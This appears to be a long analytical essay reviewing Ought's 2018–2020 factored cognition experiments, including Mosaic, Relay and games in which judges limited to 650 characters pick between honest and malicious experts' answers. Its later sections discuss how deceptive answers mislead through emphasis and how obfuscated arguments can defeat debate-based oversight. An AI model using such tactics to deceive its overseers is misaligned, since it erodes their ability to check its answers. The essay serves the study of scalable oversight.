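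In its early trials, Ought asked participants to hold back, for example by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. This put them in the odd position of trying to solve a problem without solving it too well. Ought later dropped these requests and let people do whatever the app allowed, so any restriction that mattered had to be built into Mosaic, where it applied to everyone equally.

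The last change, adding oracles, was a response to the overhead. Some subquestions can obviously be split further, such as whether a name appears in a paragraph, and having a group spend ten minutes on one is a waste. An oracle is a participant with all the background information and no budget limit, who answers such questions directly. The other participants can then spend their hour on the parts where it is unclear whether splitting will work.

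This saves a lot of time, but it changes what a success means. If a tree with oracles produces the right answer, a full tree would have produced it too, provided that ordinary participants could have matched the oracle's answers. The method is sensible as long as the oracle's questions really are easy, and whoever assigns them has to judge that in advance. An oracle also knows the whole passage and may, perhaps without noticing, write a more helpful answer than an isolated person could have. Ought didn't report a check on this, such as giving some of the oracle's questions to ordinary participants afterwards and comparing the answers.

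### What the sessions showed

Ought called the sessions exploratory and said they were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Its tentative view was that the method seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but thought the sessions had probably not yet reached the really difficult part of the problem.

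Both judgments are plausible, but the first is a forecast, since the groups had solved only a few questions. The second is probably more important. Everything a reader needs to answer an SAT question is in a short passage, and a fluent adult already knows the concepts, so the passages could not test the slow learning that Stuhlmüller's textbook example requires.

The choice of participants also limits what the results show. People from OpenAI and MIRI knew what iterated amplification was and why isolation mattered, and many of them presumably cared whether it worked. Stuhlmüller defended the choice in a 2019 comment, arguing that it is easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the question of interest, and that the early sessions were meant to get good feedback on the setup, not data. Most improvements to Mosaic did come from participants' suggestions. Stuhlmüller added that the experiments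 were changing a lot from week to week, and that stopping to scale up any one version would have been a mistake.

That is a good reason for keeping the sessions small, but a weaker one for leaving out a comparison. Ought could have timed each participant answering a few similar SAT questions alone, whatever version of Mosaic was in use that week. This would have taken perhaps an hour per person and replaced the estimate of 5 to 10 minutes with a measurement.

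### Relay: ten minutes each

Mosaic had people divide up their thinking as a tree of questions. Ought also wanted to know what people would do if left to divide it up themselves, so Ben Goldhaber, a contractor, built a simpler app called Relay.

The difference is easiest to see in the notation of Ought's taxonomy. Let H be a person with a fixed, short amount of time and x the problem. In a relay of three people, the result is

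H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

which has to be read from the inside. The first person gets the problem, the information that two people will follow, and an empty page ("init"). The second gets the problem, the number 1 and whatever the first person left. The third gets the problem, a 0 and whatever the second left, and has to finish. Ought calls this iteration, and the tree of Mosaic recursion. Iteration allows any number of steps, on one condition: each person must be able to read the notes and add to them in the time available.

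Every player in a relay can see the whole problem, so the format alone doesn't test whether people can solve subtasks without knowing the larger task. The time limit partly tests this, because if a problem takes ten minutes just to understand, a player can contribute only by doing a smaller job that an earlier player has set out.

The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the paper that proposed iterated amplification. His example was a puzzle about cube numbers whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes. He doubted he would get far in ten minutes but was 75% confident he could solve it in five hours. Relays are interesting for problems like this one, which a person could solve alone but not in a single turn.

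Goldhaber took the problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. In one of the easier ones, you have to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The site checks answers automatically, so it was clear whether a group had succeeded. Each player had ten minutes to work, using a shared document for notes and a code editor in the browser, before the next player took over both. Goldhaber and his colleagues thought that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem, and they expected the relay to be substantially slower.

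The games ran from September to November 2018. By Ought's count at the end of that year, 98 people had signed up and made 281 ten-minute attempts on 40 problems, for a total of about 47 hours. They solved four of the problems. In July 2020 the organisers gave totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours, with the same number of problems and solutions. A few late games could account for the difference.

Some of the individual games show more than the totals do.

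| Problem | Turns | Time, at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Half an hour | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Significant progress, not solved |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Not solved because of one wrong line, probably |

On Prize Strings, the players built quickly on each other's work and took no longer than one person might have. Their attempt at A Scoop of Blancmange counts as a failure only because Project Euler requires the exact digits, and a human examiner would have given the group nearly full marks.

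Pandigital Step Numbers took up about a seventh of all the time people spent on Relay. The program tracked digits with a list of true-or-false values, and one line set the first digit's value to false when it should have been true. Player after player inherited this mistake, and it was still there at the end of the chain. Someone who had written the whole program would have had a fair chance of finding it, but a newcomer had ten minutes to understand the puzzle, then the code, and then suspect a line that looked like all the others.

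### What helped and what wasted the ten minutes

One player later compared the experience to returning to their own project after a long break, having not written down what to do next, but under time pressure. On some problems, the player quickly understood the question and what the others had done. On others, they found a ten-page document recording everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the entire turn, leaving no time even to rephrase them for the next person.

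The player's most productive turns were on problems where somebody had left a clearly defined task. In one puzzle about prime numbers, for example, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing the puzzle. The factored cognition hypothesis requires self-contained subtasks like this one, and the players had arrived at it without an app that forced them to. The player also noticed that dividing the work this way can fail for debugging, because tracking down a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

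A ten-page document breaks the condition that makes iteration possible, as the notes have become too long to read in one turn. Groups tried to prevent this in several ways:

- They labelled their notes, with square brackets or by striking things out, so that later players could see what to skip.
- Some used part of a turn, or all of it, to tidy the document, restate the problem more simply and list the next steps.
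- They wrote tests that showed whether a piece of code was correct, which saved the next player from having to trust a stranger.

In at least one document, the players also wrote down a rule that some turns should be used only to organise the notes. Ought thought these strategies reasonable but did not think it had learned anything substantial about which ones work best. It had not assigned strategies to some groups and not others, so it could only observe what the players chose to do.

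A good turn in a relay often looks unproductive. A player who spends ten minutes cleaning up the notes may help the group more than one who rushes through half of a clever idea. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this. The 98 players made 281 attempts, an average of just under three each, and a smaller group of regulars did much of the work, so most players probably stopped before they had learned how to play.

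### Why nobody could say what had failed

The chains produced four solutions to 40 problems, but the experiment's design doesn't let us conclude that factored cognition works poorly. Skill at Project Euler problems varies enormously, and Ought said that some of the players could not have solved these problems even with unlimited time. Chains of such players may have failed for reasons unrelated to dividing the work. Nobody had tested the players beforehand, so the organisers couldn't tell which chains had the necessary skills.

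It is less clear what the bugs show about decomposition. They came from working with strangers whose code participants had no time to check. That problem is arguably inherent in decomposition, since any scheme that passes partial results between isolated workers will also pass on their mistakes. But iterated amplification would use copies of one model instead of a random sample of volunteers, and a well-designed scheme would include steps for checking. Relay had neither, so its bugs show that the problem exists but not how serious it would be in iterated amplification.

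The biggest weakness is probably how little time the players spent in total. They averaged seven turns per problem, or 70 minutes, which is within the 20 to 90 minutes that the organisers thought one person would need. Fifteen of the 40 problems had fewer than five attempts, so players spent at most 40 minutes on each of those. If Relay's overhead was similar to Mosaic's, even at the low end (6 times), a problem that takes one person 20 to 90 minutes would have taken a relay 2 to 9 hours. All 40 would have needed 80 to 360 hours, and Relay had 47. The two setups differ, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that most groups would have run out of time even if the method worked as well as hoped. Ought would have learned more by spreading the players over five or ten problems.

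The main limitation was that the organisers never gave the same problems to similar programmers working alone for the same total time. Their figure of 20 to 90 minutes was an estimate. In their 2020 account, they concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at Project Euler problems than the usual way of working. They kept the "probably" because they had not made a rigorous comparison. Goldhaber thought there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question, because the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the composition of the teams or the software.

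For a better test, the organisers could have admitted only programmers who had already solved a few comparable puzzles alone, then randomly assigned them to work alone or in a relay. Each problem would have needed enough hours for a slow method to finish. Another group could have worked in ten-minute turns but returned to the same problem each time. Comparing the three groups would have shown how much of the loss comes from interruptions and how much from handing work to a stranger. The hard part would have been recruiting enough programmers.

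By the end of 2018 Ought had started running Relay with small teams to deal with some of these problems, but it later paused the project. It kept using question trees, which are closer to iterated amplification, and made running more experiments with several participants its first priority for 2019. It also began looking for a full-time employee whose main job would be to run them.

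## 2019: judges who could read only 650 characters

Ought ran many more experiments with several participants in 2019, but first it changed the task. In March it switched from what it now called factored generation, in which people work out an answer together, to factored evaluation, in which they decide which of two finished answers is better. Ought illustrated the change with a question about the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation, a participant reads the sentence and lists its nouns. In factored evaluation, a participant only has to say which of two answers already given, "dog" or "cat", is better.

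Anyone can make that choice at a glance when the text is a short sentence. This gets harder when the text is a long article that the participant isn't allowed to read in full, because the choice has to be split into smaller choices.

### Why Ought switched to checking answers

Ought's first reason was that experts can already produce good answers whole, and machine learning systems trained directly on questions and answers might learn to, so there is no need to build those answers out of small pieces. With a reliable way to check their work, Ought could use their answers directly. This also eases the worry that a safer way of training would yield weaker systems, because it doesn't matter to the checkers how an answer was produced.

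Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one. Ought's example was a Sudoku, which can take an evening to fill in, though anyone can confirm a finished one by going through its rows, columns and boxes. But the rules of Sudoku settle every case, and Ought ultimately cared about questions like those about laser eye surgery, where two conflicting answers can be hard to check even when both are written down.

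The third reason came from the earlier experiments, where tasks of any interesting complexity had needed extremely large trees of work. Oracles, the participants with full information, could answer for whole sections of a tree, but someone then had to decide which sections were worth working through in full. Ought could have given that decision to an adversary who wins by finding a place where splitting the task fails, but such an experiment is already close to factored evaluation.

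The last reason concerns training. Suppose a person's list of nouns is "dog, house, rain", and a model that can't copy it exactly produces either "dog, house" or "dog, house, barked". Each differs from the person's list by one item, so that list alone doesn't show which is worse. A judge can choose between them, and the model can learn from the choice. In terms of iterated amplification, the 2018 experiments corresponded to a model that learns by imitating the combined team, and factored evaluation to one that learns by reinforcement, adjusting towards whatever earns a reward.

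Ought thought working systems would probably use both factored generation and factored evaluation, or a method that combined their strengths, so it presented the switch as a better direction for now.

### The rules of the game

Most of the games were about short texts that the judge had never seen. Ought's standard example was an album review from Pitchfork, an online music magazine. Leaving out some details, it went like this:

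1. A judge receives a question about the review, such as what its author thinks of the album.
2. Two experts who can read the whole review each give an answer. One is honest and the other is malicious, and the judge doesn't know which is which.
3. The judge can read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words, so reading the review is impossible.
4. The judge can ask the experts up to six further questions before deciding.
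5. Each of these questions starts a new game. A different judge sees only that question and the experts' two answers to it, and has to pick the honest one by the same rules. The answer that this judge picks goes back to the first judge.
6. The process stops when a judge picks an answer without asking anything.

The judges could trust that quotations were genuine, because nobody could lie about what the review contained or where in it a quotation came from. But a genuine quotation can still mislead: if a critic wrote that an album "should have been a triumph", a malicious expert could quote only "a triumph".

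Stuhlmüller described the experts' instructions in a talk in June 2019. Ought told the honest expert to read the text and be as accurate and helpful as possible. The malicious expert had to write an answer that seemed plausible but that anyone who had read the whole text would clearly recognise as wrong. The malicious expert won if the judge accepted that answer. The honest expert earned no reward for winning. Stuhlmüller said there should be one in the long run, but that for now Ought relied on participants to do the right thing.

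He demonstrated the method with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge had to decide whether the plan had fundamental problems or could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Someone who has never heard of the project can't choose between these answers, so the judge asked for the best argument for one of them. The reply was that the television programme *MythBusters* had proved you can build a boat out of pykrete.

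The judge then asked how strong that argument was. Further judges considered narrower questions, until one had to decide only whether the *MythBusters* team doubted that the idea would work at full scale. One expert quoted a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quoted a passage in which the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. Only the second passage answers the question, so this judge could choose without knowing anything about ships or the war.

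The example shows how a hard choice can become an easy one, but Stuhlmüller picked it as a demonstration, and the malicious expert's last move is weak. Quoting something about the boat floating would have been more convincing.

The game takes opposing answers from debate and isolated workers from iterated amplification, so no judge follows the whole exchange as a debate judge normally would.

The game was easier for the judge than real training would be, because one of the two answers was always meant to be right. Ought asked its audience to imagine the answers as two samples from a language model, with the judge's choice as the reward. Both samples from a model could be wrong, and then even a judge who reliably picked the better one would end up with a bad answer. Many rounds of such choices might still push a model in the right direction, but a game with a designated honest expert can't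 show that.

### More than 60 participants and no success rate

By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked more than 150 hours a week. In 2018, the Relay players and the participants in the seven Mosaic sessions had put in only about 97 hours in total. At the $25 an hour Ought offered, 150 hours a week would cost about $195,000 a year, roughly a fifth of Ought's spending.

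Participants worked remotely and took turns at any time of day. Ought had advertised for people willing to spend 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because it expected them to need practice, but they averaged about two and a half hours. Mati Roy helped to manage the contractors, and Jungwon Byun, who joined as chief operating officer in June, ran operations for the experiments. In its October update, Ought thanked the participants for putting up with changing rules and for sneaking jokes into their malicious answers.

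To succeed, Ought had to show that judges consistently chose the honest answer even against a very strong malicious expert. In October it wrote, "We haven't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably in this reading comprehension context." It didn't report how many games judges won and lost, so readers can't tell whether they did slightly worse than Ought hoped or little better than a coin toss. It also didn't report how often a judge who asked no questions would have guessed right, though Ought (2020) made that check in its next experiment, on film reviews.

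The claim is hard to test partly because it covers every possible malicious strategy. Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter that human experts may never find the best way to cheat, so a judge who beats them might still lose to a cleverer opponent. Ought therefore gave the malicious expert many advantages that the honest one didn't have. This makes a win for the judge more impressive, but a loss is harder to interpret because either the method or the size of those advantages could be to blame. Shah called the work distinct progress, but thought it was still too exploratory for big conclusions.

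I think he was right. Stuhlmüller had said in June that Ought had taken roughly six months to reach its current setup, and that he hoped for relatively conclusive evidence on limited sets of questions over the next year or so. Ought ended the factored evaluation experiments about six months later. Its main findings were about why the games were so hard to run.

### Good strategies did not emerge from play

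Ought had set up the experiments as a game, hoping that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts. It thought that if it fixed the rules and gave people feedback, the best strategies would spread as more of them tried to win. Players developed some interesting habits, but Ought concluded that this was a poor way to find strategies.

Many of the players' methods were suited to the game's rules and to Pitchfork reviews. This was a sensible way to win, but Ought wanted methods that would carry over to questions such as whether to have an operation. Strategies were also hard to find, for Ought's employees as much as for the participants. Ought came to think that it needed a few people working on the problem with full concentration, and that a background in probability and logic helped. When it advertised for participants, it had said that skill with language would probably matter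 more than skill with maths. That may well be true of playing the game, as opposed to devising strategies for it.

Ought described four strategies, which staff and participants had first written up for internal use:

- **Claim Validation**, by Erol Can Akbaba. The judge splits each answer into separate claims and asks the experts for evidence for each one, and for arguments about whose evidence is better.
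- **Malicious Credences**, by Liam Donovan. The judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it are probably misleading, and then asks for the evidence that should most change the judge's mind.
- **What procedure should I use?**, by Christiano and William Saunders, who had joined Ought in May as a research intern. The judge always asks the experts how to decide between the two answers, and then does what the chosen reply recommends.
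- **Factored Justification**, by Saunders, and a similar method that Roy called Factored Explanation. The experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard layered format before any questioning starts, and the judges check the two arguments.

Ought thought none of them was enough on its own, but that each could be developed into something better. It didn't publish results for them individually, but some of their weaknesses are easy to see.

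Claim Validation works well when a wrong answer contains a false statement, but less well when every statement is true and only the emphasis is misleading. A natural way to lie about a review is to mislead by emphasis. For example, an expert could truthfully list four songs the critic liked and leave out that the critic found the album dull.

In Malicious Credences, a liar has no reason to give honest probabilities, so the numbers alone are of little use. The setup helps by giving the honest expert a chance to warn the judge about a particular trick before the judge falls for it.

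Asking for a procedure is the most general of the four, since the same question fits any subject. But the honest and malicious experts will recommend different procedures, and another judge then has to choose between them, which may be as hard as the original question.

Under Factored Justification, both sides commit in advance, so a malicious expert can't change the story as questions come in. It also replaces the open-ended task of inventing good questions with the narrower task of checking steps. Ought's next experiment, on film reviews, used similar arguments.

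The players' failure to find good strategies is only weak evidence against factored cognition, because the hypothesis requires that some way of splitting the work exists, not that part-time contractors will find it. But someone would have to find it before anyone could use the method, and Ought's own staff, who understood the purpose of the game, had found this hard too. Shah concluded that people who supervise AI systems may need a lot of training before their feedback is worth learning from.

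### One mistake could decide a game

The second obstacle was carelessness. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage. An honest expert might accidentally give a wrong answer, or a judge might select the wrong one, and the malicious expert would win without fooling anyone.

Splitting a task makes this worse, because the final result can depend on several people in a row. If each judge is right nine times out of ten and the outcome depends on five judges in sequence, all five will be right only 59% of the time.

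Ought planned to deal with this by ensembling, which meant giving the same piece of work to several people and letting them vote. If three judges vote at each step in the example, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time and the whole chain is right 87% of the time. This requires three times as many judgments.

The figures are my own illustration, and they rest on the strong assumption that mistakes are unrelated. That holds for slips of attention, but not when a malicious expert has written an answer designed to look right to any reader, because voting can't correct an error that all three people make. Ought proposed ensembling for avoidable mistakes, where it makes sense.

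### Trees that would not finish

Ought had hoped to avoid the enormous trees of 2018, but they recurred. What it called an extreme example ran for more than two months without a decision on the original question. By then, participants had asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments.

If the first judge asks all six questions, and each of the six new judges also asks six, the tree already has 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions. The tree in Ought's example also had 42, though Ought didn't describe its shape. One more level brings the total to 258. Each subquestion needs at least an honest answer, a malicious answer and a decision, and Ought's example took between four and five assignments for each.

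Over two months, 195 assignments come to only about three a day. Participants probably spent far more time waiting for one another than working, because a judge who asks a question can't continue until both experts have replied and another judge has decided, possibly after asking questions of their own. The 22 participants also averaged about nine assignments each in the same tree. Some of them may have been experts, who were allowed to know the text, but it is hard to keep judges from learning about the rest of a tree when so few people are working on it.

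An unfinished tree is useless as evidence. Ought couldn't say whether a strategy led to the right answer if the game never produced one.

### Following a single branch

Ought's solution was Most Interesting Branch, a version of the game in which the two experts agreed on one path down the tree to dispute and accepted each other's answers everywhere else.

If every judge asks six questions and there are three levels of questions below the original one, playing out the full tree takes 259 judges. Under the new rule it takes four, the first judge and one at each level for the single question that the experts still dispute. This also makes ensembling practical, since even five people voting at each step would make only 20 judgments. Ensembling would also be more necessary, because a single path has no other branches to make up for a bad decision.

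Irving and colleagues justified debate by comparing the full set of arguments about a question to all the possible continuations of a game of Go. Nobody can examine them all, but one game between strong players is evidence about whether the first move was good, because each player looks for the continuation that hurts the other most. Similarly, if a malicious expert picks the branch of the argument where the judge is easiest to fool, and the judge gets that branch right, the judge would probably have got the others right too.

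*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) has since given the argument mathematical support. In its proof, one debater, Alice, works through the judge's whole computation step by step. The other, Bob, points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that place. For any problem a debate can settle, the number of steps needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

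But Bob has to know where the error is. In Ought's game the rule rests on several assumptions about the experts:

- The honest expert can tell which branch contains the flaw in the wrong answer, and doesn't concede a false statement that turns out to matter.
- The malicious expert is good enough to attack where the judge is weakest. One game between beginners says little about the best first move in Go, and one branch chosen by a mediocre liar says little about the rest of the tree.
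- The flaw is in one place. If a wrong answer misrepresents the tone of a whole review, every individual branch may look harmless.

Someone who has just read a short album review can probably meet the first condition, but it is much less likely to hold for the problems that made people want these methods. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which a claim breaks down into many subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest side can then only guess. With six subclaims, it would pick the right one one time in six, and if the same thing happened again one level down, it would be right both times one time in 36. OpenAI's debate experiments had revealed this problem by 2020, and researchers were still working on it five years later.

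The Most Interesting Branch rule was therefore a reasonable way to finish games about reviews, but success with it would have shown less about expert knowledge that can't be looked up in a page of text. Ought wrote in its October update that the rule was already in use, but did not report how many trees finished under it or how often the honest answer won.

### The review board and the plan for the rest of the year

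In the same update, Ought announced an experiment review board of ten academics whose judgment on experiments it trusted. Ought hoped they would help it run its own experiments more rigorously and bring its research to more people. These purposes differ from those of the similarly named university committees, which protect people who take part in research.

Little else about the board is public. Ought didn't name the members in the announcement. A later version of its team page listed its three directors and Noah Goodman, an adviser, but no review board. In its account of the film-review experiment, Ought thanked many participants and three people who commented on the text, but didn't mention the board. The members may have given advice privately, but Ought announced the board seven months after it had switched to factored evaluation and about two months before it stopped those experiments,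 so they can't have had much influence on the design of the games with the 650-character judges.

For the following months, Ought planned to stop having participants invent their own strategies. Its employees would instead devise methods that they thought should reliably pick the right answer on any subject, and participants would carry them out. Ought would also start with single-layer trees instead of whole ones, and add layers only after finding out how reliable each step was.

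## January 2020: the experiment on arguments about film reviews

Ought tried out its plan for small trees almost at once, and the result is the most complete it published on factored evaluation. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues, came out on 11 January 2020 and included the kind of figures missing from the October update. Each judge saw one step of a short argument about a film review and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The researchers then searched for the most favourable way to combine the judgments. With that method, the group reached the right verdict on 34 of 49 arguments, compared with 25 for someone who rejected every argument unread.

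Evans (2020) shared the work with other alignment researchers a day later in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. He was on the team, and the Future of Life Institute's grant helped fund the work.

The experiment dropped the questioning that had made the album-review games slow. Two experts wrote out the whole argument before any judge saw it, much as in Saunders's earlier strategy of Factored Justification. The judges only rated the steps and could not add any, so every tree of steps could be completed.

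### Turning an argument into a tree

For each trial, Ought picked at random one of what it called Roger Ebert's film reviews. It evidently drew on Ebert's website, which also carries other critics' work, since at least two of the reviews discussed below are not by him. The experts then built a claim tree, an argument laid out as a main claim, the subclaims that support it and the quotations that support those:

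1. An expert reads the whole review and writes a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert has to be at least 90% sure that the claim is true, or just as sure that it is false.
2. The same expert writes subclaims that support the root claim, and picks quotations from the review that support each subclaim.
3. A second expert, who has also read the review, picks rebuttal quotations meant to undermine each step. They might show that the review doesn't support a claim, or that a supporting quotation means something else in context.

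When the root claim was false, the first expert therefore did the malicious expert's job and the second did the honest expert's. When it was true, the roles were reversed. The second expert could reply only by quoting the review, up to 200 characters per step. As in the earlier games, judges could therefore trust whatever they read in a rebuttal, but the second expert could not explain in their own words what was wrong.

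Ought made three versions of each tree, which it called depths:

- At **depth 0** the judge sees only the root claim and has to guess.
- At **depth 1** the judge sees the root claim, up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and up to 200 characters of rebuttal.
- At **depth 2** the subclaims stand between the root claim and the quotations, and different judges rate the different steps.

For example, a depth-2 tree with three subclaims has four steps. In one step, a group of judges sees the root claim, the three subclaims and the rebuttal quotations, and says how likely the root claim is if all the subclaims are true. In each of the other three, judges see one subclaim, its quotations and the rebuttal to it, and say how likely the subclaim is given those quotations. All the judges answer with a probability from 0% to 100% and write down their reasons. They never see the review, which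 might be 5,000 characters long.

Depth 2 arguments are a small-scale test of factored evaluation. At depth 1, the whole case for a claim has to fit into 200 characters of quotation. At depth 2, each subclaim has its own quotations, so the argument can draw on much more of the review without any judge reading much more. If dividing the work helps, judgments should be more accurate at depth 2 than at depth 1.

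### The weakest-step rule

If the quotations support every subclaim, and the subclaims together establish the root claim, then the root claim is true. An argument for a false root claim must therefore contain at least one invalid step, and Ought accepted a root claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

To decide whether a step had failed, Ought combined at least four people's judgments of it, which is the ensembling it had proposed in October. It took a chosen percentile of the judgments and compared it with a chosen threshold. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. There are three gaps between the four numbers, and a quarter of the way along is three quarters of the first gap, so the result is 10 + 0.75 × 10. With a threshold of 23%, the step fails and the root claim falls with it, however convincing the other steps are. Had Ought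 chosen the 50th percentile, the combined judgment would have been 25% and the step would have passed. In symbols, with Q<sub>n</sub>(s) for the n-th percentile of the judgments on step s and T for the threshold, Ought accepted a claim when

min<sub>s</sub> Q<sub>n</sub>(s) > T.

This rule doesn't allow for small doubts that add up. If each of four steps is independently 80% likely to hold, the whole argument holds only 41% of the time, yet it would pass at any threshold below 80%. This may not matter much for arguments of four or five steps, but the deep trees Ought hoped to build eventually would need a rule that accounts for it.

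Ought could make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a false claim that it accepted, and a false negative is a true claim that it rejected. It summed them up in three standard measures:

- **Precision** is the share of accepted claims that are true.
- **Recall** is the share of true claims that it accepted.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all claims, true or false, on which it reached the right verdict.

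Ought prioritized precision and tried to raise recall only as far as it could while keeping precision high. This makes sense if the verdicts will one day be used to train a model, because accepting a false claim would reward the model for a misleading argument. But a method can achieve high precision by accepting very few claims, so precision has to be judged together with recall.

### The best results

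The researchers built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of the 49 root claims, 24 were true and 25 false. The judges made 2,722 judgments, with 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where the trees had 4.2 steps on average. Ought reported a mean of 18.86 judgments per step at depth 0, but 826 divided by 49 is 16.86, so this is probably a typo.

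Judges at depth 0 couldn't tell which claims were true. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose one or the other, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Random guessing would get 25 or 26 right on average, and 20 or fewer about one time in twelve. This was a useful check because it shows that people couldn't recognise the false claims by how they sounded or by what they already knew about the films.

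For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
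| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

At depth 2, where the method performed best, Ought rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Of the 11 claims it accepted, 10 were true.

The counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51 trees, although Ought said it had restricted its analysis to 49. It probably forgot to drop the two incomplete trees at these depths, one of which must have had a true root claim and the other a false one. Without them, and with the same settings, accuracy at depth 1 would be between 0.63 and 0.67, depending on whether the verdicts on those two trees were right. Depth 2 would then lead depth 1 by one to three trees.

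The depth-0 column also shows how much the search for good settings can achieve by itself. Those judges had nothing to go on, yet the best settings still gave an accuracy of 0.55 and perfect precision, because two true claims happened to get slightly higher guesses than the rest. The depth-2 result is clearly better, so I wouldn't attribute it to the search alone. But it includes only 11 accepted claims, so a 95% confidence interval for its precision of 0.91 runs from about 0.59 to nearly 1. That interval also doesn't account for Ought having chosen the settings to fit these same trees.

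### One sceptic could sink a true claim

The best settings at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments, which is almost exactly the lowest of them. In effect, they rejected a claim if any judge put any step below about 23%. This is odd, since Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional mistakes, as a majority vote does.

This may explain why recall was so low. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average. If each judgment had an independent 2.7% chance of being far too low, for instance because somebody misread a quotation, a true claim would get through all 32 without such an error only 42% of the time, which is the recall Ought measured.

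Under the same rule, adding judges would have made true claims more likely to be rejected, though more opinions should make a verdict more reliable. Every step had at least four judgments, but some had more because Ought wanted to give its participants a steady supply of work. At the same rate of slips, a valid step would fail about 10% of the time with four judges and about 28% with twelve.

A low percentile worked best because most judges were too trusting. The average judgment was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert knew the claim was false. Some true claims got a high probability from nearly everyone, but there was no false claim that nearly everyone recognised as false. When a false claim came with supporting quotations, a typical judge leaned towards believing it, while one or two others noticed the problem. Averaging would have hidden their judgments.

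### Other settings, much weaker results

Ought was open about how much the results depended on the settings, and reported three more combinations for depth 2. The table lists them with the best one.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

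The last two settings are both reasonable. Someone choosing before seeing any data might well have required three quarters of the judges to think a step more likely valid than not, which is roughly the third row. With those settings, Ought accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and 8 of the 25 false ones. If the judgments had been unrelated to whether the claims were true, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance about one time in six.

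In the counts Ought gave for another part of its analysis, nine false claims but only one true claim had a step that fell below 25% at the 25th percentile. A rule that rejected just those ten trees would have been right on 32 of 49, an accuracy of 0.65. It would have accepted 23 of the 24 true claims but also 16 false ones. Raising the threshold to 50% would have rejected eight more false claims but also 11 more true ones. So a very low rating was a good sign that something was wrong with the argument, while a middling one was almost no help in judging whether the claim was true.

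Ought had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but decided that the new experiment differed too much for the comparison to be helpful and didn't report how the threshold performed. This is a pity, because it would have been the only result that didn't depend on settings chosen from the same data. Ought could also have chosen the settings on 48 trees, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every tree. The data is public, so others could still do this.

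The third row's figures are also inconsistent. Ought used those settings to study the mistakes one by one, and wrote that 9 of the 49 trees were false positives. Its list names nine different trees, but a precision of 0.60 with 12 true claims accepted implies eight, as does the accuracy of 0.59. Ought also reported 12 false negatives, which matches the recall of 0.50, but listed only 11. Ties could explain both discrepancies. If the weakest step of one false claim and one true claim came out at exactly 50%, counting a tie as a pass gives 9 false positives and 11 false negatives, and counting it as a failure gives 8 and 12. This is a guess, though judges who are unsure often answer 50%. Either way, each count differs by only one tree, which changes none of the conclusions.

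### False claims that passed

Ought traced the nine false positives mainly to two problems, and most trees had both. In eight trees, the judges failed to notice that evidence for some part of the claim was missing, and in eight, a single step was too demanding for them.

In one of Ought's examples, the root claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". Two quotations from the review supported it, one describing the activists as rich kids angry at their parents and the other describing the film as one about "slumming brats". A judge who reads only this will probably think the activists are teenagers, but the rest of the review shows that the reviewer meant immature adults.

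Ought put this in terms of probability. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. The quotation alone makes the claim look likely, and the full text makes it very unlikely:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A rebuttal has to lower the first probability to the second in 200 characters. Sometimes a passage of perhaps 300 characters would have been enough, and sometimes the relevant hints were scattered over the whole review. Ought said various statements in this review showed that the activists were too old for high school, but the statements were hard to condense into a short quotation.

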